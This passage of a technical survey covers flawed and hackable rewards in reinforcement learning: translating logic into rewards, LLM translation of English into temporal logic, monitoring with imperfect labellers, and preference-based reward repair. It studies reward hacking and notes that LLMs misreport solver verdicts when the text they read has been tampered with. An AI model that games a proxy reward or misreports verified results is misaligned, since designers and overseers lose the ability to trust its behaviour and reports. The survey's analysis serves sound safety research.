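where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is a point with the numbers d^π(s, a) as its coordinates, and each reward makes one direction "uphill". If the uphill directions of two rewards differ at all, some short move goes uphill for one and downhill for the other. A set with volume has room for that move.

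A small edit can make two rewards hackable even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Suppose there is no discounting and a delivery to bay A is truly worth 1, a delivery to bay B 0.9, and parking 0. An edit raises the value of B to 0.91, which leaves the order unchanged. A policy that delivers to A with probability 0.905 and otherwise parks has a value of 0.905 under both rewards. This is higher than the value of always delivering to B under the original reward (0.9) but lower under the edited one (0.91), so the two rewards are hackable.

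Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when one considers only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets have volume. The result changes for a finite set of policies. For example, the edit would be harmless if the robot could only choose between always going to A, always going to B and always parking. They also prove that in any finite set where at least two policies behave differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This is why some omissions were safe in their cleaning example, where the robot either cleaned a room or did not.

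When all randomised policies are allowed, two non-constant rewards rank them alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that adds the same amount to every policy's value. If every state is reachable, this term has the potential form when averaged over the possible next states. Rescaling and potential-based shaping are then essentially the only edits that keep the whole ranking.

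The theorem does not measure how much damage an edit does. In the example with two bays, the reversal reduces the value to the designer by 0.005. In general, if an edit changes the reward by at most e at each step, it changes a policy's value by at most e / (1 − γ), so switching to a policy that scores higher under the edited reward can lose at most 2e / (1 − γ) under the original. But an edit that is small at each step can still be large in total. The bonus of 0.02 per step for staying off the walkway is small compared with a delivery worth 1, yet with γ at 0.99 it can add up to 2, enough to make the robot stop delivering.

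Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition is strict partly because it is symmetric, so it also counts policies that are excellent under the true reward but score badly on the proxy, even though a learner is unlikely to find a complicated policy of that kind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the reference-policy definition in *Correlated Proxies* as less strict. By that standard, the edit to bay B is harmless because the best policy for the edited reward still goes to A.

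### From a formula to a discounted reward

Potential-based shaping starts from a reward that already expresses the task. But the warehouse designer has a formula, which a program must turn into a reward before shaping can apply.

The reward may have to depend on what happened earlier in the run. If the robot has to visit a scanner before the bay, reaching the bay should earn a reward only when the robot has already visited the scanner. A *reward machine* handles this by combining a reward function with a small automaton. Here the automaton would have one state for "not yet scanned" and another for "scanned", and the machine would reward reaching the bay only in the "scanned" state.

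Memory doesn't solve the problem of discounting, though. Suppose the robot can reach the bay by an aisle or by a lift. The aisle gets it there in one step on 60% of runs and otherwise leaves it stranded for good. The lift has a 1% chance of coming at each step, so the robot may wait a long time but will certainly arrive. The lift is therefore better for the formula "reach the bay", which it satisfies with probability 1, against 0.6 for the aisle. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ at 0.99, the aisle is worth 0.59 and the lift only 0.50. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the lift worth 0.91, and so the better choice, but if the lift were ten times slower, the aisle would be worth more again.

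Alur and colleagues prove that, for some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward machine fails to preserve the best policies for "reach the target" under some transition probabilities. They argue by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some machine and discount factor γ always work.

1. Take a hall where the aisle always gets the robot to the bay and the lift never comes. The machine must value the run that arrives above the run that waits forever, by some margin ε.
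2. Choose a time t so late that all rewards after it are together worth less than half of ε. Discounting guarantees that such a time exists.
3. Now let the lift come eventually, but so rarely that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at time t. Let the aisle fail on a tiny fraction of runs. Up to time t, both routes look nearly the same to the machine as they did before, so it still prefers the aisle.

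The lift now reaches the bay with certainty and the aisle does not, so the machine's best policy is the wrong one. The argument doesn't rely on the machine's memory being finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. A similar proof works for safety formulas such as "never enter the walkway".

Somebody has to choose the reward before anyone knows the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues review several translations that preserve the best policies once γ, or a similar setting, is high enough. How high depends on those probabilities, so in practice people pick a large value and hope it is enough.

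The designer might not mind this failure. If the lift takes a million steps on average and the aisle works 999 times in 1,000, she would probably want the robot to use the aisle. Her formula sets no deadline, so it ranks a delivery next year equal to one today. The discounted reward departs from the formula in this hall but may be closer to what she meant.

### No fixed amount of practice is enough

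A program could also skip the translation and learn from the formula directly. For discounted rewards, some learning algorithms have a guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses an accuracy and a level of confidence, then uses them and the sizes of the environment and the specification to calculate a number N in advance. With the chosen confidence, the learner will at most N times output a policy that falls short of the chosen accuracy.

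Alur and colleagues prove that no learner can offer this for safety formulas. Suppose the robot must choose between two parking spots, stay there forever and never enter the walkway. One spot is level, so the robot is safe there forever. The other slopes very slightly, and at each step the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of rolling onto the walkway, so it will certainly do so eventually.

If the learner watches each spot for 500 steps, it has at least a 99% chance of seeing no roll, in which case it cannot tell which spot is level. More practice would help in this hall, but the designer must fix the amount of practice, N, before she knows how steep the slope is, and for any N there is a slope too gentle to notice. No policy is close to the best both when the first spot is level and when the second is, so a learner that is usually right in one case must usually be wrong in the other. The proof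 can be adapted to "reach the target".

### Average reward and memory

Discounting fails because late events count for too little. The *long-run average reward*, the mean reward per step over an endless run, avoids this problem. For "reach the bay", a reward machine can give a reward of 0 per step until the robot arrives and 1 per step ever after. A run then averages 1 if the robot ever arrives, however long it takes, and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value equals its probability of success. Alur and colleagues use this machine to show that reachability and safety formulas have faithful translations into average reward.

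Formulas about recurring events are harder. Suppose the formula is "visit the bay again and again" and the machine tracks only whether the robot is at the bay. A robot that returns once in a million steps satisfies the formula. But during its long absences, a machine with finite memory cycles through the same few states as it would if the robot never came back, so the average reward is almost the same as for never returning. A robot that stays at the bay must score higher by some fixed margin. If the route to a spot where it can stay fails on a tiny fraction of runs, taking that route still earns a higher average reward than the rare but certain visits, even though it satisfies the formula less often. Alur and colleagues concluded that no machine of this kind works in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

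Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that any objective written in linear temporal logic, or in the somewhat larger class of ω-regular objectives, can be translated into a long-run average reward so that a policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the original objective. The reward must have memory. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on a long-run average, so under a reward without memory, a car that never visits the station scores as well as one that visits it once. The two cars can be scored differently if the reward depends on a record of whether the car has visited never, once or more than once.

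The general construction searches for a region where the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula. For "visit the bay again and again", this might be the hall and the bay. The machine links each state in the region to a single action, chosen so that the robot keeps returning to the bay, and stops giving reward if the robot does anything else. If it gave a reward of 1 for every step in the region, the robot could collect the full reward by idling in the hall.

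The program starts without a list of possible moves, so the machine also records the moves that have occurred and works out the region from them. When the robot discovers a new move, the machine updates the region and lets the robot try again.

Le and colleagues prove two facts about this machine. First, for every policy π,

average reward of π ≤ P^π[ζ ⊨ φ]

Second, for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the original policy's probability of success. Together, these facts imply that the highest possible average reward and the highest possible probability of success are equal. A policy within 0.05 of the best average is therefore within 0.05 of the best probability, so the translation is robust as well as optimality-preserving. The first fact has the same form as the bound for refinements. A policy's true average reward never exceeds its probability of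 success, even if the policy is badly trained.

### What learning in the limit leaves open

Le and colleagues also show how to learn a best policy by repeatedly running a PAC learner for discounted rewards. In round k, their algorithm sets γ to 1 − 1/k and runs the learner to find a policy within 1/k of the best, with at most a 1/k² chance of failure. The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.6, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once γ is close enough to 1 and the accuracy is fine enough, a nearly best policy for the discounted reward is exactly best for the average. So from some round onwards, every policy the algorithm outputs is a best policy for the formula.

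Nobody can tell which round that is. Alur and colleagues' result on parking spots rules out a bound that holds for all transition probabilities, and they note that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. If the designer stops training after a week, the theorem guarantees nothing about the policy she has then. She can estimate its success rate from test runs, but a test of 1,000 steps would probably miss the slope.

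The machine can also be enormous, because its memory must hold any set of moves. A hall of ten squares with four actions has 400 conceivable moves, and so 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets, a number with 121 digits. If the program is given the possible moves in advance, even without their probabilities, a machine about as large as the formula's automaton is enough. The proofs also assume finitely many states, all of which the robot can observe.

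For a narrower class of formulas, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns from average reward without the series of discounted problems. The algorithm covers "absolute liveness" formulas, such as "visit the bay again and again". If a run satisfies one of these formulas, it still does no matter what is added to its beginning.

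The designer can also change the formula. Alur and colleagues cite a theorem that PAC learning is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach a bay" does not meet this condition, but she can fix that by adding a deadline, as in "reach a bay within 500 steps." This refinement rules out the delivery next year, which she never wanted, but too short a deadline would also reject some deliveries she would have been happy with.

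## What do soundness proofs leave unproved?

A program can prove that adding a deadline to "reach a bay" produces a refinement. The proof compares two formulas, but the designer wants to know what a robot will do. Five steps connect her idea of a good delivery to the final success rate, and each can introduce errors.

| Step | Possible error in the warehouse | Does a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
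| intent to English | she doesn't mention damage | no |
| English to formula | the formula attaches a time limit to the wrong event | no, though some methods bound the rate of errors |
| formula to rewritten formula | the rewrite accepts a run that the original rejected | yes, for a sound method |
| named conditions to real states | software labels part of the walkway as ordinary floor | no, the proofs assume correct labels |
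| measured to true success rate | the test runs were lucky or unrepresentative | no, but statistics gives a margin of error |

AutoSpec's theorem covers only the step from the original formula to the rewritten one. The theorems on turning logic into reward also start from a given formula, and they assume correct labels.

### From English to a formula

Language models now do much of the translation from English into temporal logic, but many English sentences have several reasonable translations. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come at the same step, the next step or any later one. Andresel and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully evaluate whether a translation is correct, because there is no agreed right answer.

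One translator uses small open models that engineers can run on their own computers. It restricts the model's output to valid syntax, shows the model similar sentences with their formulas, and returns any parsing errors for correction. On 70 requirements, its best version produced valid syntax 97.1% of the time and a formula equivalent to the expected one 78.6% of the time.

On a harder set of 36 sentences, the translator got 75% right, but its library of examples contained near-copies of some of them. With the near-copies removed, it got 50% right, and five of its 18 mistakes were plausible alternative readings. An older tool, which let a person correct parts of the translation, had reached 86% on the same sentences.

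The library can also determine how an ambiguous sentence is translated. Suppose the designer writes, "Whenever bay A and bay B are not free, the robot eventually returns to its charger." This could mean that the robot returns when either bay is occupied, or only when both are. For a sentence of this form, the translator produced the first reading when the library contained a similar sentence with that reading, and the second when it did not. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with that example, which the designer would probably never see, the translation changed too.

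Automatic checks catch some of these errors. Andresel and colleagues combined three contradictory requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there are never any requests", which contradicts the third. The solver reported a contradiction, as it would have for a correct translation, but its list of conflicting formulas revealed the mistake. Without the third requirement, the mistranslated set would have been consistent, and a system could have satisfied it vacuously by never receiving a request.

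*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows how many errors can pass such checks. Its translator produced well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial formulas for 86.2% of its test sentences, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. So at least 58% of its outputs passed every check but had the wrong meaning. General-purpose models from 2024 did worse, with 7–15% of their formulas equivalent to the reference.

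These scores depend on how the researchers decide whether two formulas match. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) checks logical equivalence with the tool Spot, which requires the formulas to use the same named conditions. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), a correct translation may name its conditions differently from the reference, so a language model judges every translation that isn't an exact match. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the reported accuracy.

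### What a conformal guarantee promises

A translator can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) add this option to existing translators in *SCP-NL2TL* and test it with GPT-5.2, which saw twenty worked examples before each translation. The model's error rate was 48% on signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with explicit time intervals, and 50–65% on ordinary linear temporal logic, depending on how difficult the instructions were.

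In one typical error, the instruction was that if one condition holds, another must hold throughout the period from 3 to 12 time units later. The translation counted the time from the beginning of the run instead. A robot told to stand still after an alarm would then have to do so only if the alarm sounded during the first 12 seconds.

A much smaller model trained for this kind of translation had an error rate of about 2%, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors were departures from the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no translator could match them all.

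Wang and colleagues give each translation a suspicion score with two parts. For the first, a language model turns the formula back into English, and another judges how well the result matches the instruction. For the second, the translator makes five attempts at the instruction, and software checks how many of the formulas are equivalent. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since 37.5% of the translations were still wrong when the attempts agreed. With both parts combined, a wrong translation scored higher than a correct one about 71% of the time.

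The score determines which translations to accept. Wang and colleagues take n instructions with known reference formulas and choose the highest threshold for which

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk the user will tolerate. With 200 instructions and α at 0.10, at most 19 of the accepted translations may be wrong. A statistical method called conformal risk control then guarantees, for a new instruction, that

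P(the system accepts the translation and it is wrong) ≤ α

This probability covers all instructions, including those the system declines to translate, so it does not bound the share of errors among accepted formulas. With α at 0.10, the system accepted 34.7% of the translations into signal temporal logic. If the probability reached the 10% limit, as it tends to with this method, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong (0.10 / 0.347). That is better than 48%, but a designer who read "10% risk" might expect only one in ten of the formulas she received to be wrong.

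The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can exceed the budget. It also requires the new instruction to be *exchangeable* with the calibration instructions, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on instructions with at least four conditions and tested on instructions with three, the system accepted wrong translations for 15.1% of inputs, against a budget of 10%. A filter for unusual instructions made no difference, because the simpler ones did not look unusual.

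"Wrong" here means not equivalent to the benchmark's reference formula. If the reference misses the intent, a translation that copies the mistake counts as correct.

### A correct rewrite with a wrong label

Once the designer has a formula, software must decide when its conditions hold. A simulator can compute at_A and off_walkway exactly from the robot's position, but in a real warehouse they may come from a trained model applied to camera images.

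Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, measured how well language models do this job. They built TRAC, a monitor that checks an AI agent's behaviour against a temporal formula. At each step, a labeller reports which conditions hold, and TRAC rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, once a robot has picked up a parcel, "pick up a parcel and later put it down" becomes "put it down". Alamdari and colleagues prove that if TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the original formula, but the proof assumes a perfect labeller. If the labeller reports a pick-up that never happened, TRAC removes a requirement that the robot has not met.

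Six language models were tested as labellers in three text environments. Accuracy was 98–99% in simulated science experiments and 87–99% in a cooking game. The third environment, a logistics task with one truck and 20 packages, is the closest of the three to the warehouse. Accuracy there was only 77–79%, and the largest models did no better than a model with 7 billion parameters. Newer models may do better.

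Even an accurate labeller makes a mistake in many runs. If it tracks a single condition, is right 98% of the time, and makes independent errors, it labels every step of a 50-step run correctly only 36% of the time. One false alarm on the walkway makes a clean run count as a violation, so Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version of TRAC that starts afresh after each verdict.

Labelling mistakes that recur in the same place are more dangerous for a rewriting program. Suppose a stack of pallets hides the painted edge of the walkway near bay A, and the camera software labels two metres of walkway as off_walkway. The robot has been delivering to bay B, on a route well clear of those two metres. The program then tightens "bay A or bay B" to "bay A", and the shortest route to A that the labels permit crosses them.

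The rewrite is a correct refinement under the software's labels. But the robot, which never entered the walkway before, now enters it on every run, while its logs show perfect compliance.

Let L be the labels that the software assigns and L* the correct ones. Refinement, together with the chance of a labelling error, gives

P[ζ ⊨ φ under L*] ≥ P[ζ ⊨ φ_r under L] − P[L and L* differ somewhere on ζ]

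The last term depends on where the robot drives. It was 0 on the old route and is 1 on the new one, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. An accuracy test on last month's recordings would not have revealed the problem. A program that keeps edits because they raise the measured success rate may favour such a route, since the mislabelled floor makes the route look shorter or easier.

One response, taken by *RM-VLM* (2026), is to treat labels as noisy evidence of how far the task has progressed. A model that can interpret images labels each condition frame by frame. The method also classifies conditions as lasting or momentary. If a lasting condition such as "parcel on board" disappears for a single frame and then returns, the labeller probably made a mistake. This can remove flicker, but it doesn't help when the pallets hide the line in every frame.

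### How much 1,000 test runs can show

With correct labels, the designer still has to estimate the success rate from a limited number of runs. For a policy that succeeds on 60% of 1,000 independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way.

The 60% success rate that Ambadkar and colleagues reported for AutoSpec is the product of separate estimates for each edge, not a rate measured over complete runs. Suppose the path has four edges, each with a success rate of 88%, so the product is 60%. The margin of error is about 2 points for each edge and 2.7 points for the product. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow little along the path, but errors in the same direction accumulate. If each edge's estimate is 3 points too high, the product is 69% instead of 60%.

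Choosing edits by their test results can push the estimates upwards. With four edits to try, AutoSpec has up to four chances to pass its 99% threshold. Suppose all four edits produce policies whose true success rate on the edge is 98.5%. With 1,000 test runs, each policy has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 25%. Testing the adopted policy again on fresh runs would remove this bias.

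Multiplying the edges' success rates can also mislead if the edges are tested from the wrong places. In the nine-room experiments, each edge's starting position could be anywhere in the region where the edge begins. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches the scanner area on 90% of runs, but always on the west side, where a conveyor blocks the way to bay A. From the east side, every delivery succeeds. A test that starts half its runs on each side measures 50% for the second leg, so the product is 45%, but the robot's true success rate is 0. Test runs of the whole task would show this immediately.

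The margin of 3 points also applies to one trained policy in one building. The five random buildings provide five observations, not 5,000, for estimating how well AutoSpec would work in another building.

A thousand runs are too few to rule out rare accidents. If the robot never enters the walkway in 1,000 runs, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. At 1,000 deliveries a day, a robot with that rate would enter the walkway about three times a day.

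### Reporting the result

The designer also has to learn the result of a proof or check, and she may read it in a summary written by a language model. Huang and Deng (2026) measured errors in this reporting step in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave five open models small logic problems along with a solver's verified verdict, and the models only had to report the answer.

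Under neutral prompts, four of the five models never misreported the verdict, and the fifth did so in 4 of 240 cases. Misreporting was far more common when someone had tampered with the other text the model was reading. Huang and Deng propose leaving the conclusion to ordinary software, which can print the answer that follows from the verdict.

Their problems had yes-or-no answers, and they note that their measure would miss partial distortions. A summary of a refinement proof leaves more room for such distortions. "The new task is a refinement of yours, given the current floor labels" could easily become "the new task is equivalent to yours" or "the robot will still do what you wanted", neither of which the proof supports.

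### What a proof of one step is worth

Formal-methods researchers can reply that proving one step still removes one source of error and makes the others easier to find. Huang and Deng argue that once a checker has validated a verdict, checking it again by hand adds nothing, so reviewers should spend their time judging whether the formula captures the original question.

Alamdari and colleagues provide evidence that separating the steps helps. They compared TRAC with language models that read an agent's log and judged directly whether the agent had broken any rules. Giving these judges the correct labels for every step in the log did not reliably improve their accuracy, so their main weakness was reasoning about the order of events, which TRAC does exactly. With a small model as its labeller, TRAC outperformed the largest judge models.

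But this comparison starts after the translation step. The researchers wrote the formulas themselves or compiled them from an existing formal language. They used TRAC's output with perfect labels as the reference answer, so an error in a formula would have affected that answer too.

A proof also becomes more valuable as the number of rewrites grows. A designer may translate her task into logic once, but a program may then rewrite it a hundred times. If an unproved method makes a harmful mistake in 1% of rounds, independently, the chance of at least one mistake in a hundred rounds is 63%. If the method is proved to produce only refinements, the final specification cannot accept a run that the original rejected, provided that the software implements the method correctly.

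Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. A soundness proof could have the same effect if the designer stops checking the steps it doesn't cover. She needs to recheck the translation only when she changes her request, but she needs to recheck the labels after every rewrite that changes the robot's route, because a labelling error that was harmless on the old route may matter on the new one.

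## Can human judgements repair a flawed reward?

People have to supply the requirements the original specification left out, such as keeping the parcel intact. The designer may already have given some of this information without noticing.

### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the settings she had in mind, not as a definition that holds everywhere. They assume she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values in the environment where she tests it.

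In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as deliveries made or steps on the walkway. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w a guess at the weights she really has in mind, and φ̃ the average feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects in the test environment. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the plausibility of the guess beforehand, and β sets the designer's assumed skill. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the fraction compares her choice with the alternatives.

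In the hall, the shortcut over the walkway is worth 0.82 before any penalty, and the permitted route is worth 0.67. The designer wrote a penalty large enough to make the robot take the permitted route. Suppose her only alternative was to write no penalty, and β is 10. If she doesn't mind the robot using the walkway, the chance that she would have written the penalty is only 0.18, because the penalty slows the robot without benefiting her. If a step on the walkway is really worth −1 to her, the chance is over 0.99. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that she minds by more than five.

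Now suppose the test hall was always dry. A penalty for driving on wet floors would have made no difference there, so its absence from the reward is no evidence of whether the designer minds wet floors.

The robot can then plan cautiously by sampling several plausible sets of weights and choosing the route with the best worst-case score across them, so it avoids wet floors if it can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The designer's test map had dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later met maps with 5% lava. It avoided the lava even when none of its 50 sensor readings directly identified lava. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted the terrain first. The robot then had to make inferences from behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which is not a simple weighted sum of the readings.

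Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions instead. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer gives more evidence at the start by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method then combines them.

The inference needs a good model of the designer. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method requires the set of rewards she could have written and a way to predict how a robot would behave under each. It can also treat an oversight as a preference. If parcels broke in the test hall and she didn't notice, the missing penalty counts as evidence that she doesn't mind broken parcels.

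### Repair by trial and error

Designers overlook things even in tiny worlds. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour with a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid of food and water, where the agent was supposed to be fed for as many steps as possible. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

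When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards made the right policy optimal, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. Most participants rated how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which makes it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. Another remarked that a positive reward for this state was "not the way to go", but submitted a reward that gave it 0.5.

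Participants also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues retested every reward with standard versions of three algorithms. Of the 22 participants whose final reward worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. With one algorithm, one participant's early reward scored about 138,000, while their final reward scored about 1,000. The count of 15 uses a broad criterion for overfitting, since it would include a final reward that did best with two algorithms and badly with the third.

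A larger computer experiment by Booth and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent did when trained on them, first with the discount factor γ at 0.99 and then at 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). A program that edits a reward until training goes well could therefore produce one that works only for the learner it was tested with.

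Booth and colleagues see the rewards that worked only in some layouts as support for inverse reward design. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layout, and for those, any inference that relies on the designer having chosen well for that layout would be wrong.

### Comparing the trained robot with a reference

Comparing two recordings asks less of a person than choosing numbers. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction g from such comparisons:

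r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction starts at zero. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of a *reference policy*, such as the previous controller or an imitation of human drivers.
3. Ask a judge which run is better in each of the k² pairs.
4. Fit g to all the judgements so far and add it to the original reward.

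Runs from the reference policy provide a contrast that may be missing among the trained policy's own runs. In one test, an agent had to water tomatoes, but the flawed reward was based on how the tomatoes looked, and they all looked watered whenever the agent stood at a sprinkler. A rival method also learned a correction, but it compared the trained agent's runs with one another. In all those runs the agent headed for the sprinkler, and in some it watered a few tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore rewarded watering those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the garden.

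### Why the method prefers to lower rewards

To fit g, the program minimises a loss with three parts:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- **L_pref** is small when the corrected reward agrees with the judge. It assumes that the judge prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(τ₂) − r(τ₁))), where r(τ) is a run's total reward. A run that is better by 2 points wins 88% of the time.
- **L⁺** applies to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly, and penalises any correction to either run.
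- **L⁻** applies to pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly, and penalises corrections to the preferred run only.

Suppose the warehouse reward gives 10 to a run that drops the parcel off a ledge and 8 to a slow, gentle run by the reference policy. The judge prefers the gentle run. The program could match her preference by raising the gentle run's reward to 11 or by lowering the ledge run's reward to 7. L⁻ penalises only the first option, so the program lowers the ledge run's reward.

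This choice affects what the robot tries next. Suppose a quick route down a padded ramp, which nobody has seen yet, gets 9 under the original reward. If we lower the ledge run to 7, the ramp has the highest reward and the robot tries it. The robot would just copy the reference policy if we instead raised the gentle run to 11. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this copying in the tomato garden when they removed L⁺ and L⁻. The agent learned to visit the tomatoes that the reference policy visited and to ignore others.

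The rule suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say most known examples of reward hacking are of this type. If a reward undervalues something good, the rule works in the wrong direction, so the program reduces λ₁ and λ₂ as it collects more pairs that the original reward ranks correctly. The method still worked on these rewards, although it needed more comparisons in the garden.

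L⁺ can also end the repair too early. Suppose the ramp run is better than the reference run, and the original reward already ranks it higher. The program then makes no change, even if a lift that the reward undervalues would be better still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this failure, in which the robot ends up with a policy that is better than the reference policy but not optimal.

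### Four tests with simulated judges

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| set pandemic lockdowns | omits their political cost | 6,241 |
| give insulin to a patient | puts treatment costs ahead of health | 1,521 |
| steer cars in motorway traffic | pays for average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| water tomatoes | counts tomatoes that only look watered | 361 |

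Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with several others. Some learned a reward from scratch, some learned a correction in other ways, and one kept the original reward but held the policy close to the reference. After two rounds, the new method performed much better than all of them except in traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. Its final policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. Across nine repetitions, it was significantly better than every other method that learned from comparisons in at least one round of each task except traffic. None of those methods significantly outperformed it once the comparisons had begun.

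Software, rather than a person, judged these runs, generating each judgement from the true reward with the probability formula in L_pref. The judgements therefore reflected the political cost of every lockdown and were wrong mostly on close calls. Performance dropped when the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato garden, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

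The number of comparisons would also be a problem for people. At a minute each, the 6,241 comparisons in one round of the pandemic task would take 104 hours. They all draw on the same 158 runs, so a judge who scored each run once might save most of that time, but the experiments did not test this.

The repaired rewards mostly still worked when the researchers used them to train new policies. In the insulin task, however, training for much longer than during the repair eventually made the patient worse off. This reward, like those in Booth and colleagues' study, suited the training conditions it had been fitted to.

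### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on *regret*, the total amount by which the policies compared over T rounds fall short of the best policy. When the program knows how the environment behaves, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ C₁ (κ√λ W + κ√d + BW√d) √(Td)

The theorem assumes that a run's total reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the weights and features have known maximum sizes W and B, and that the judge follows the probability formula. C₁, κ and λ are further constants. The √T factor is important because it means that a hundred times as many rounds raise the bound on regret only tenfold, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to a tenth. A similar bound holds when the program has to learn how the environment behaves, if there are finitely many states and actions.

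The theorem applies to a more elaborate version of the method. When comparing the trained policy with the reference would provide too little information, this version looks at the policies that could still be the best and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. That calculation is impractical for large tasks, so the researchers left it out of their experiments, and the bound does not cover them. They checked the bound on environments with six states and 729 policies. Regret grew more slowly than √T, but they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, which was too wide to rule out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

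Another theorem shows that, in the simpler version, if a further round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference. If it were worse, the judge would have preferred some reference run to some run of the trained policy, and the repaired reward would have to rank those runs the same way, which is impossible if the trained policy is optimal for that reward. The proof requires a judge who makes no mistakes and compares every possible run of the two policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this theorem covers their experiments, but their simulated judges made mistakes.

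They also show that the repaired and true rewards are then unhackable with respect to these two policies. This property is far weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues showed to be rare.

### Restricting the policy instead

The designer can also leave the reward alone and keep the robot close to behaviour she trusts. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose this in *Correlated Proxies*. Since a flawed reward may go wrong only in situations that a trusted policy rarely or never meets, they train the robot to maximise

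J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²

where J is the policy's value under the flawed reward. The quantity χ² measures how differently the new and trusted policies spend their time. For each step the new policy takes, divide how often it takes that step by how often the trusted policy does. The average of these ratios, minus 1, is χ².

Let r be the correlation between the two rewards on the trusted policy's steps, and measure gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations. Then

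true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.6, and the flawed reward is high on half of the trusted robot's steps and low on the rest. A new policy takes only the high-reward steps, each twice as often as before. Both χ² and the proxy gain are then 1, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.8) / 0.6, or about 0.33. If the new policy spent all its time on a tenth of the trusted robot's steps, χ² would be 9, and the bound would guarantee a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeded 2.4. If the new policy went anywhere the trusted robot never goes, the bound would not apply.

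Language-model training commonly uses a simpler penalty, which compares the actions the two policies choose in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail in the insulin task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step is almost identical to the trusted one by this measure, but it lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward in four of their tasks. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

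| Task | Trusted policy | Flawed reward alone | Flawed reward, kept close | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
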